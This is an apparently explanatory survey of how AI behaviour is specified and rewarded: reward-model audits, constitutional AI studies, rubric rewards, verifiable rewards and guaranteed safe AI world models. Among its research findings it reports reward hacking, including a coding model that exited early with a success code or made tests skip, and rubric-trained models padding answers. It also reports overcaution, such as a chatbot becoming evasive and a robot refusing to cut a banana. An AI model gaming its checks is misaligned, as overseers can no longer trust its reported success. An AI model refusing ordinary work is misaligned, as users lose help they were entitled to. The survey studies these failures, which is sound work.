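Reward models for chatbots are too large for anyone to plot every output. An auditor can instead change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the model's judgement changes. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models this way, using ten kinds of change. Five altered the user's request, for example by adding typing errors or a meaningless web link. The other five altered the answers, for example by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text or translating it.

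The test uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. The reward model's scores give the probability $M$ that the better answer wins, according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. The auditor makes the change and calculates the new probability $M'$.
3. The difference $M - M'$ is the loss of confidence.

The size of the effect is the average loss divided by its standard deviation. To check whether the effect could be due to chance, a program randomly flips the sign of each difference, repeats this many times, and counts how often the result is at least as bad as the real one. Because the auditor runs ten tests on each model, the method also corrects for the false alarms that come from running many tests.

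In the published table, 22 of the 26 models lost a statistically significant amount of confidence on ordinary conversations under at least one change. Fifteen did so both for changes to the request and for changes to the answers, although the figure in the paper's text is 21. Translation affected all 22, and synonyms affected 20. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on conversation and safety. One did very well on code and poorly on safety, so a model's stability in one area is weak evidence that it can be trusted in another.

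A reward model that loses confidence may still prefer the better answer. To test whether the loss matters, Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train language models, once on clean data and once on data with the same kinds of changes. The more fragile the reward model was in the audit, the worse its language model did after training on the altered data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. GPT-5 judged the answers, and ten models is a small sample.

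This kind of test checks only for the changes on its list, and it can't detect a factor that the reward model ignores. A model that gave every answer the same score would pass, because its confidence would stay at 50% whatever the auditor changed. To find an omission, an auditor needs to change something that *should* matter, such as the dose in a medical answer, and see whether the score moves.

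### Checking behaviour without reading formulas

Some recent methods let people check a specification without reading formulas. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, have a language model translate a person's request into signal temporal logic and then translate the formula back into English. The person reads the English version and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. In one example, a user asks for a blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula uses $F$ ("eventually") where it should use $G$ ("always"), so the English version describes a blind that is closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The user objects, and the second formula is correct.

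In a test on 500 requirements written by experts, strong language models translated about 89% correctly at the first attempt and between 98.0% and 99.2% with feedback. One of the smallest models improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, because it couldn't use the corrections.

These results are compatible with the capture-the-flag experiment, in which English text made no significant difference. Ye and Yin's users check whether a formula matches what they meant, while the participants in the earlier study had to work out everything a formula allowed. An accurate English version of the van's rule would be "at some point the van is at the customer, and at some point it is at the depot". The designers might well accept this version, loophole included, because it is close to what they had in mind.

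A specific example makes the loophole easier to see. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a program that learns a specification from people's verdicts on example behaviours. It starts with a few labelled examples and lists every formula, up to a certain size, that agrees with them. It then repeats these steps:

1. It takes its current best guess and a rival formula from the list.
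2. It searches for a sequence of events that one of them accepts and the other rejects.
3. It asks the person whether that sequence is acceptable.
4. It deletes every formula that disagrees with the answer.

If no sequence distinguishes the two formulas, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival formula without asking anyone. For the van, the program would eventually have to compare the rule with the loophole and the corrected one. It might show the designers a drive that starts at the depot and ends at the customer's house. They would reject it, and the program would drop the faulty rule.

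The program can also ask simple questions, such as whether something required is missing. In one run, it found the rule that a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next after 16 labelled examples with such a hint and 20 without. Across 36 target rules, it always found the right one when it compared its guess with every remaining candidate. This took, on average, fewer than seven questions beyond the first ten examples, though the list could contain up to 5.1 million formulas.

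A simulated teacher that never made mistakes answered all of these questions. A real person will sometimes make one, and a single wrong label eliminates every formula that disagrees with it, including the correct one. The reanalysis of Greenman and colleagues' data suggests that the bias towards approving may also affect people who judge examples. The experiments assumed that the designers knew roughly how long the correct formula was.

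The program can finish with a test on new examples drawn at random. If a learned rule gives the wrong verdict on more than 1% of such examples, it has less than a 5% chance of getting 300 right in a row. To reach the same confidence for an error rate of one in 100,000, somebody would have to label about 300,000 examples, and the result would still apply only to situations that are as common in the test as on the road.

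The program's designers also have to list the factors that can appear in an example. If they list the depot, the customer and the van's speed but not pedestrians, two drives that differ only in whether the van hits a pedestrian will look identical to the person labelling them. Labelling examples can correct a rule about the listed factors, but the designers still have to think of which factors to list.

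## How detailed should the written criteria used to train language models be?

Designers of language models can write their criteria in ordinary English and have another language model apply them, which lets them leave factors undefined. For example, "Choose the less harmful answer" works as an instruction even though it doesn't define harm. In experiments so far, a one-sentence principle has done almost as well as a long list when a large and well-behaved model applied it. The long list did far better when researchers reversed the model's sense of good and bad. However, a model trained to satisfy a long list learns to include everything the list mentions and can get worse at whatever the list leaves out.

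### From written principles to a reward

*Constitutional AI* is a training method from the AI company Anthropic, and the list of principles it uses is called a constitution. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe how the list becomes a reward:

1. Researchers collect questions that might bring out bad behaviour, such as whether an AI would resist being switched off.
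2. A language model writes two answers to each question.
3. Another model, the *feedback model*, reads the question, both answers and one of the principles, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. The researchers train a reward model to reproduce these probabilities.
5. They train a chatbot by reinforcement learning to score highly on the reward model.

Suppose the feedback model gives an 80% probability that answer A is better than answer B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model should then score A higher than B by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points.

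The reward model takes only the question and an answer as input, not the principle. Its scores come from thousands of cases in which the feedback model applied the principle. People can therefore read the constitution to learn what the designers asked for, but they can't read the resulting reward and have to test the reward model to find out what it favors.

When there are several principles, Kundu and colleagues pick one at random for each comparison, because earlier work had found that this makes the reward model more robust. When principles conflict, the reward model therefore learns a compromise that nobody wrote down. For example, if A has a probability of 90% under one principle and 30% under another, the reward model will learn something close to the average, 60%.

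### One principle or twenty?

Kundu and colleagues wanted to discourage a chatbot from saying five things: that it wants power, wants to preserve itself, wants to copy itself, likes taking risks or has an identity of its own that it insists on. They wrote four principles against each, and a general constitution of nine wordings of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity.

Kundu and colleagues trained one reward model on each constitution, using the same questions and answers so that only the principles differed. They tested the models on nine sets of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The model trained on the general principle did nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles on some traits, and slightly worse overall. It did worst on statements about identity, where it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that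 this trait has less to do with the good of humanity.

The general principle was effective against these traits in a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but not in one with 52 billion. The specific principles also worked much better in the larger model, although the smaller one could already recognise simpler traits such as a desire for power.

The general constitution never mentioned toxic language or crime, but a reward model trained with it on a broader set of questions identified ordinary harmful answers better than a model of the same size trained partly on people's judgements of harm. The feedback model had evidently learned from its training text that such answers are bad for humanity.

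The general principle also left out helpfulness. A chatbot trained on that principle alone became evasive after about 250 training steps and kept telling users to consult a human expert. This may be because an unhelpful answer is rarely bad for humanity. When the researchers added an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness, the chatbot stayed helpful and was nearly as harmless as one trained on more detailed principles.

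These experiments measured what the chatbots said about power and survival, and a chatbot could say the right things and still act differently. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a general principle leaves its interpretation to the AI. That interpretation depends on the training text and probably varies by culture, language and era.

### Cutting a long list down

Some principles in a long list may duplicate others. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove duplicates from an earlier Anthropic constitution with 58 principles. The researchers had a language model apply every principle to the same 300 conversations and recorded which of two answers each principle favoured. Two principles that nearly always favour the same answer are probably redundant, even if their wording differs greatly. The researchers kept 15 principles that didn't duplicate one another and whose choices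 formed stable groups.

They then trained one model on each list. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 and learned directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

| Test | No constitution | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists attempts to get around its safeguards (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Handles requests for misuse safely (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
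| Refuses harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

The shorter list did better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. With only one trained model per list, small differences, such as 0.700 versus 0.688, could easily be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that three quarters of the principles added little.

Kyrychenko and colleagues did not show that either of their trained models followed its constitution. They had a language model compare each trained model's answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. On average, the trained models won only about 46% of these comparisons, so they did slightly worse than the original by their own principles. They did well on concrete prohibitions, such as not being aggressive (63%), and badly on broad aims, such as putting humanity first (about 25%).

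The failure on broad aims fits Kundu and colleagues' finding that small models can't make much use of a general principle. But the model that applied the principles was also small and may have been a poor judge. In a separate test, its choices under a single principle matched people's only 57.8% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

### Long and short constitutions for robots

Two studies from Google DeepMind compared far more constitutions by not training a model on each one. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, put each of 339 constitutions into the prompt of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They described a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, and asked the model whether following the instruction would violate the constitution. The score was the share of answers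 that matched human labels. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, did the same with 182 constitutions and dilemmas based on science fiction.

The researchers also ran an adversarial version of each study, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly obeying its constitution. They did this to show how much of the good behaviour comes from the constitution and how much from the model's own sense of what is right.

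Language models wrote most of the constitutions. In one method, *auto-amending*, a model is given a rule and describes a situation in which it would go wrong. The rule is then amended to cover that situation, and the process repeats. For example, a rule that a robot may never injure a human would prevent it from performing surgery, so the rule might be amended to require the robot to minimise harm instead. Ten rounds can expand a page of rules to the length of a book.

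| Constitution | Characters | Science fiction, normal | Science fiction, reversed | Robot safety, normal | Robot safety, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 91.0% | 70.9% | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 92.6% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules | About 17,000 | 90.5% | 82.5% | 83.9% | 79.6% |
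| 128 rules, amended ten times | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% | 85.8% | 81.4% |

The two tests overlap, because the robot-safety questions include some from science fiction. The row with no constitution is also not quite comparable to the others, because the model had no constitution to check the instruction against and had to answer the vaguer question of whether it was desirable.

Extra detail made almost no difference with an ordinary model. In the science-fiction test, the single line "Do what is best for humanity" scored 91.0% and the longest constitution scored 91.5%, a difference of one answer out of 189. But with the reversed model, the single line scored 44.4% and the longest constitution scored 92.3%.

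Sermanet and colleagues explain this with a rule against leaving a fenced area. A model can check whether a robot has left the area without any view about what is good. But to apply "best for humanity", it has to rely on the judgement that the researchers had reversed. A detailed constitution therefore gives some protection against a model with bad values.

A longer list helps only in some cases, though. The reversed model was told to obey its constitution and apparently did. A model that had acquired bad values in training might ignore its constitution, and then a longer list wouldn't help.

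The content of the rules evidently matters more than their number or length. In the robot-safety study, the constitution of 12,545 characters in the table scored 78.9% with the reversed model, while a different one of 12,520 characters scored 63.4%. After being amended once, the weaker constitution was twice as long, but its average score had fallen from 74.5% to 72.5%. The longest constitutions would also fill about 100 pages, which few people would read, let alone check for loopholes.

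Specific rules also caused some errors. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because a rule in its constitution required it to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing.

### Judgement, rules and the law

AI companies face the same choice when they write documents describing how their products should behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude is long, but much of it consists of reasons instead of rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard to argue a model out of. But it objects that they don't cover every situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly.

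Anthropic also worries that training a model on a bad rule could change how it behaves in unrelated situations. A model that must always recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when this clearly doesn't serve the person, might learn that it is the sort of system that protects itself first. Anthropic therefore keeps its list of absolute prohibitions short, limiting it to cases where a mistake would be so harmful that predictability matters more than flexibility, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

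OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on detailed provisions. It ranks instructions by who gave them, so a developer can restrict what a user may ask for but can't override OpenAI's own rules. It distinguishes rules that nobody can switch off from defaults that users can change, and illustrates many provisions with sample conversations that contain a good and a bad answer. Broad goals such as helping people and preventing harm often conflict, and provisions like these settle some of the conflicts in advance. They also let an outsider point to the particular provision that an answer broke, which is much easier than showing that a model exercised poor judgement.

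Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance for a rule, so rules take more effort to write. Under a standard, drivers have to predict what a court will decide and the court has to decide it, and this effort recurs with every case. Rules therefore save effort overall in situations that come up often.

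Language models change this calculation because they can apply standards with very little time and effort. Kundu and colleagues' feedback model applied a vague principle to 97,706 pairs of answers, which would take a court centuries. Saving effort is therefore a weaker reason to write detailed rules. The better reason is that people want to know beforehand what a model will do, or don't trust its judgement.

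*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the models themselves to judges. A judge starts with a general rule and looks at how earlier courts applied it, and each new decision makes the rule's meaning more specific. The paper cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought lawmakers have trouble regulating the future because they don't know what situations will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. Better forecasting could help only with the first problem. If the designers of a delivery van have never considered whether it should cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, careful drafting won't reveal their answer. A principle together with a growing collection of decided cases lets them postpone such decisions until the situations arise.

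### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a single question, and it can be much more specific than a constitution, which applies to every conversation. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name a certain drug, state its maximum dose and say when to call a doctor. Developers use rubrics to train models on questions that have no single correct answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. A grader, usually another language model, returns $g_k = 1$ if the answer fits the criterion and $g_k = 0$ otherwise. The reward is

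$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer earns points for every desirable thing it contains and every undesirable thing it avoids, and the total is always between 0 and 1. A blank answer can therefore score well above zero. With one desirable criterion of weight 3 and one undesirable criterion of weight −2, for example, it scores 2/5 for avoiding the undesirable thing.

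Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child. The critical criterion, that the answer gives a safe dose, has a weight of 3. Four easy criteria have a weight of 1 each: the answer mentions the label, suggests fluids, says when to see a doctor and uses short paragraphs. The weights add up to 7.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, with a safe dose required |
|---|---|---|
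| Safe dose and all four easy criteria | 1 | 1 |
| All four easy criteria, unsafe dose | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0 |
| Safe dose only | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |

With the plain sum, the answer with the unsafe dose scores higher than the one that gives only a safe dose. Raising the critical criterion's weight above 4 would fix this, but with 20 easy criteria the weight would have to exceed 20. Each criterion that the designers add for completeness makes the critical one count for less, unless they also raise its weight.

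The alternative is to require the critical criterion, so that an answer without a safe dose scores zero whatever else it does. This can reverse what the model learns. Mahmoud and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that generates several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose that three of four answers meet only the easy criteria and the fourth gives only a safe dose. With the plain sum, the average is 0.54, and training makes the safe answer less likely. Requiring a safe dose lowers the average to 0.11, so training makes that answer more likely.

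Requiring a criterion has drawbacks too. If none of the four answers gives a safe dose, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The requirement also increases the effect of grading errors. If the grader mistakes an unsafe dose for a safe one in an otherwise good answer, the plain sum rises by 0.43, while the sum with the requirement rises from 0 to 1. A criterion should therefore be required only if the grader can check it reliably.

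### When the grader makes mistakes

A rubric-based reward can go wrong because the grader misapplies the criteria or because the criteria omit something. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they trained one version with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Both graders used the same rubrics.

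Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three models rejected. Because they counted only unanimous rejections, the true share of mistakes was probably higher.

| Measure | Medical, weak grader | Medical, strong grader | Science, weak grader | Science, strong grader |
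|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, on a 7-point scale | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

A grader that agrees with the panel more than four times out of five on answers from before training may still be inadequate, because training then rewards whatever the grader gets wrong. By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the model was not actually doing about two thirds of what it appeared to have newly learned. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

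On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, the medical model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The reward from its own grader kept rising, so developers who watched only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the graders' mistakes by cause. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but not its dose. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or didn't fully support. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the proportions due to each cause were nearly the same.

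This suggests a use for more detail that the researchers didn't test. Designers could split "names the drug and its maximum dose" into two criteria, so the grader has less to overlook in each. But an answer that named the drug without the dose would then get half the credit, even though an incomplete medical instruction can be worse than none.

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They call it the *self-internalization gap*, and they calculate it in these steps:

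1. They show the model a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers.
2. They calculate how probable the model finds each of these answers, per word fragment, when it can see the rubric.
3. They calculate the same thing when it can't see the rubric.
4. They subtract the first figure from the second, using logarithms of the probabilities, and average over 300 questions.

The gap is usually negative because the answers are written to fit the rubric and are less likely without it. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. With a weak grader, the gap stopped improving around the middle of training, which is when the developers should have stopped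 training. But the gap can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it treats answers written to fit the rubric as the ideal.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong grader didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel members to compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained using the strong grader. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

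The trained model improved only in completeness, by 1.07 points on the 7-point scale. Its scores fell by 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Even if the share of false claims stays at 5%, an answer that grows from 20 claims to 60 will contain three errors instead of one.

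The rubrics were long enough, with about 26 criteria per question, but 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the grader to check whether a claim was true or something was absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

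By a rough calculation, the first change added 13 percentage points to the reward and the second subtracted 0.2. Failing every one of the criteria about truth and absence would have lost the model only about 4 points, so it had very little incentive to be right as long as it was thorough.

Rubrics can easily end up like this because someone who knows the subject can list the ten facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be false, misleading or padded. The HealthBench rubrics, which doctors wrote, also give 76.1% of their weight to things an answer should contain.

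The judges without rubrics were language models too, and doctors might not have agreed with them. The link between the kind of criteria and the drop in quality is a correlation, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting.

The experiment changed only the grader. Better grading helped, roughly halving the loss of quality in medicine, but the experiment doesn't show what a better rubric would do. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria against specific faults and updating the rubric during training. More criteria of the usual kind would probably make the padding worse. Updating seems more promising, because a fault like padding may appear only after training has begun, when the designers can see it and write a criterion against it. The model could then develop another fault that the new rubric omits.

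### Checking only the final answer

Some questions allow a much simpler reward. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Researchers call these *verifiable rewards*. They contain almost no structure, since they don't describe good reasoning or style.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. In the first experiment, R1-Zero, the reward checked only whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the required place. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team avoided a learned reward model because they had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining one would have taken more resources and complicated the process. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for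 American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages, because nothing in the reward discouraged this. For the final model, the researchers added a reward for staying in one language, even though this slightly lowered performance. They still needed learned reward models for open-ended requests, where a program can't check the answer. They used these models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use led to reward hacking.

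A fixed check removes the fallible grader, but it can be just as incomplete as a rubric, as SpecBench's hidden tests showed for coding agents. A model may also be able to interfere with the check. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned two ways to do this while training on coding tasks. It ended the program early with an exit code that signals success, before all the tests had run, or triggered an error that made the testing software skip the tests. Both tricks earned the full reward on many tasks without working code.

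Higher scores don't prove that the reward was right, either. Mahmoud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models improved substantially on verifiable tasks even when the training reward was spurious. The training seems to have brought out abilities the models already had. A team that tried only one reward could easily credit it for the higher scores.

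## How much must a world model contain before a safety guarantee can rest on it?

A world model can support a safety guarantee with very little detail, as long as it allows for everything that could break the guarantee. To prove that a van will stop in time, its designers can ignore the chemistry of rubber and describe the road with a single number for grip, provided that number is no higher than the road's actual grip. How much else the model must contain depends on what they want to guarantee.

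### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, a program that works out how well the AI satisfies the specification in the world that the model describes. Formally, such a system consists of four things:

$$\langle \pi, m, \psi, V \rangle$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $m$ the world model, $\psi$ the specification and $V$ the verifier. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1. For the van, this could be the probability that it never hits anyone. The verifier calculates or bounds the value, and the designers use the policy only if the result is good enough.

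The guarantee holds only relative to the model because the real world doesn't appear in $\psi(\pi, m)$. If $m$ is wrong, the van can still crash even if the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for too much rather than too little. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the specification.

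The policy can remain unreadable. This is useful because a world model may be much simpler than a policy that does well in that world. The rules of chess fit on a page, for example, but nobody can write down a strong player's strategy so briefly. An auditor could read the rules, and a verifier could then prove that a chess program can't lose within 20 moves, however the opponent plays. Testing the program against human opponents would only show that those people hadn't found a way to win.

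### Two models of a road

Suppose that the van is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears. If it brakes as hard as the tyres' grip allows, and if we ignore reaction time, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g = 9.81$ m/s² the acceleration due to gravity. The designers could describe the road in either of these ways:

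- Friction is 0.8, which gives a stopping distance of 25.5 m.
- Friction is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, which gives a stopping distance of up to 68 m.

With the first model, the verifier will approve a policy that keeps 25.5 m of clear road ahead. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the van would need 40.8 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 44 km/h. With the second model, the verifier will reject that policy and require 68 m, which is also enough on the wet road.

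Only one of the two models is safe here, though both are one line long and equally easy to read. An auditor therefore has to check whether a real road could have conditions the model doesn't cover. Even the second model fails on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, where the van would need 102 m to stop.

The second model makes the van more cautious than it usually needs to be. If the driver's view ends 30 m ahead, the van has to stay below 48 km/h even on a dry road, where it could safely do 78 km/h. A richer model can remove most of this excess caution. Suppose the van measures friction to within 0.05. When it measures 0.8, it can rely on at least 0.75 and needs only 27.2 m to stop from 20 m/s. When it measures 0.5, it can rely on only 0.45 and needs 45.3 m.

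The extra detail lets the van drive faster but doesn't make it safer. It also gives the auditor more to check, because the guarantee now depends on the sensor being accurate and on the road ahead being no more slippery than the road under the wheels.

### Sound abstraction and nondeterminism

The second road model is a *sound abstraction* of any road whose friction stays between 0.3 and 0.8. This means that it is simpler than the real system but still allows for everything the real system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea with these ingredients:

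- $f$ is the detailed system, which turns each state into the next one, possibly with some randomness.
- $a$ matches each detailed state to one or more simplified states.
- $g$ is the simplified model, which turns each simplified state into the next one.

The abstraction is sound if

$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g,$$

reading each side from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and we then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify first and let the model take the step. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the model must allow for everything on the left.

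In the van example, the detailed state includes speed and friction, while the simplified state includes only speed. On a road with friction of 0.5, one second of braking slows the van from 20 to 15.1 m/s. The model with a range of friction values allows any speed from 12.2 to 17.1 m/s after that second, which includes the real result. The model with friction fixed at 0.8 allows only 12.2 m/s, so it isn't sound for this road.

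If the condition holds at every step, the real van can never reach a state that the model rules out, so a proof that no crash happens in the model also holds on the road. The model may still contain crashes that could never happen in reality. A sound but loose model can therefore lead designers to reject a safe plan, but it can't lead them to approve a dangerous one, as an unsound model can.

The friction range is also an example of *nondeterminism*, which means listing what could happen without saying how likely each possibility is. It is useful for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability. In the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, a world model is a function

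$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

The world model takes a state in $S$ and an action in $A$ and returns a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation in $O$ and the next state. If each set contains only one distribution, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. If a set contains several, the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

Suppose the van's designers will accept at most a 5% chance that a pedestrian steps into the road during a manoeuvre. The manoeuvre passes if the model's estimate is 2%, but not if it is a range from 0% to 10%, because the worst case is above the limit.

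### Modelling people

Nondeterminism matters most where the model has to include people, because a model of people may not be able to be both readable and accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model with both properties would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. But a readable model can include the range of things people might do without predicting which they will do. For example, the rule "a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 m/s" is short, and anyone can check it.

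It is also very restrictive. At 30 km/h, the van takes 2.8 seconds to stop if friction is as low as 0.3. In that time a pedestrian could run 8.5 m, so anyone standing on an ordinary pavement could get in front of the van before it stopped. If the guarantee had to cover all these cases, the van would have to drive very slowly through every busy street.

The designers could narrow the list, for example by assuming that adults on the pavement don't suddenly run into traffic. The van could then drive normally, but the guarantee would fail whenever one did. Even if nobody can predict a pedestrian's exact path, the list can safely leave out movements that we can be practically certain won't happen, such as someone running at 15 m/s, but the things that people do only rarely are difficult cases.

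### What each level asks of an auditor

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if built. Some levels use *probabilistic causal models*, which represent what influences what and with what probability. For example, such a model might represent that rain lowers friction and that lower friction increases braking distance.

| Level | World model | What an auditor has to do |
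|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data and the code | Test the AI itself |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Compare its predictions with what really happens |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Check that it gives enough weight to models that experts trust |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | Have experts examine every part |
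| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Check the laws, the proof and the measured starting conditions |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Read the specification |

The levels measure how good the grounds are for believing a world model, not how detailed it is. A one-page model could be at level 3, above a level 1 black-box simulator that represents every raindrop. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to reach level 4 or 5, which seems generous, since a person can write "friction is 0.8" by hand without good evidence for it.

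Level 4, the most ambitious, rests on the claim that current physics is accurate for everything an AI system is likely to do. But even perfect physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority, but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still challenging to construct. Designers can also mix levels, such as by combining a rigorous model of the van's brakes with a weaker model of the people around it.

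There is a similar scale for specifications.

| Level | Specification | What an auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing to check the AI against |
| 1 | The intuitions of a panel of human judges | Find out whether the judges are consistent and who chose them |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Read the text and test how the AI applies it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules about a few properties | Read the rules and look for loopholes |
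| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Read the logic and test each network |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | Check every part and how the parts combine |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules about safety in general | Do the same as at level 3 for a much longer text |
| 7 | Everything that people might want in any context | Compare it with the whole of human values |

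A constitution that a language model applies is at level 2. At level 4, the van's rule might be never to enter a crossing that a neural network classifies as occupied. The rule's logic is easy to read, but an auditor would still have to find out what the network classifies as "occupied".

The broader the specification, the more the world model has to contain. Designers don't need a world model for a rule about the van's own commands, such as a speed limit, but they do need one for a promise never to harm anyone, because in some possible worlds any movement would hurt somebody. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, its designers would need a model of what happens to people who follow the advice.

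Verifiers have levels too, from 0 to 10. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least level 8, at which the verifier can report how much of the space of possibilities it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. People don't have to understand the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. But they have to understand the world model and the specification, which can be hard even when the text is short, as the experiments on reading specifications showed.

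### What is a guarantee worth if the model is sometimes wrong?

Suppose that the world model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and that the verifier has proved that the van is safe for $n$ steps in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the van will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, it is 99%. A van that makes ten decisions a second completes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, the guaranteed probability would be about 6% even with the smaller $\epsilon$. Raising it to 99% would require a model that is wrong at no more than about one step in 29 million.

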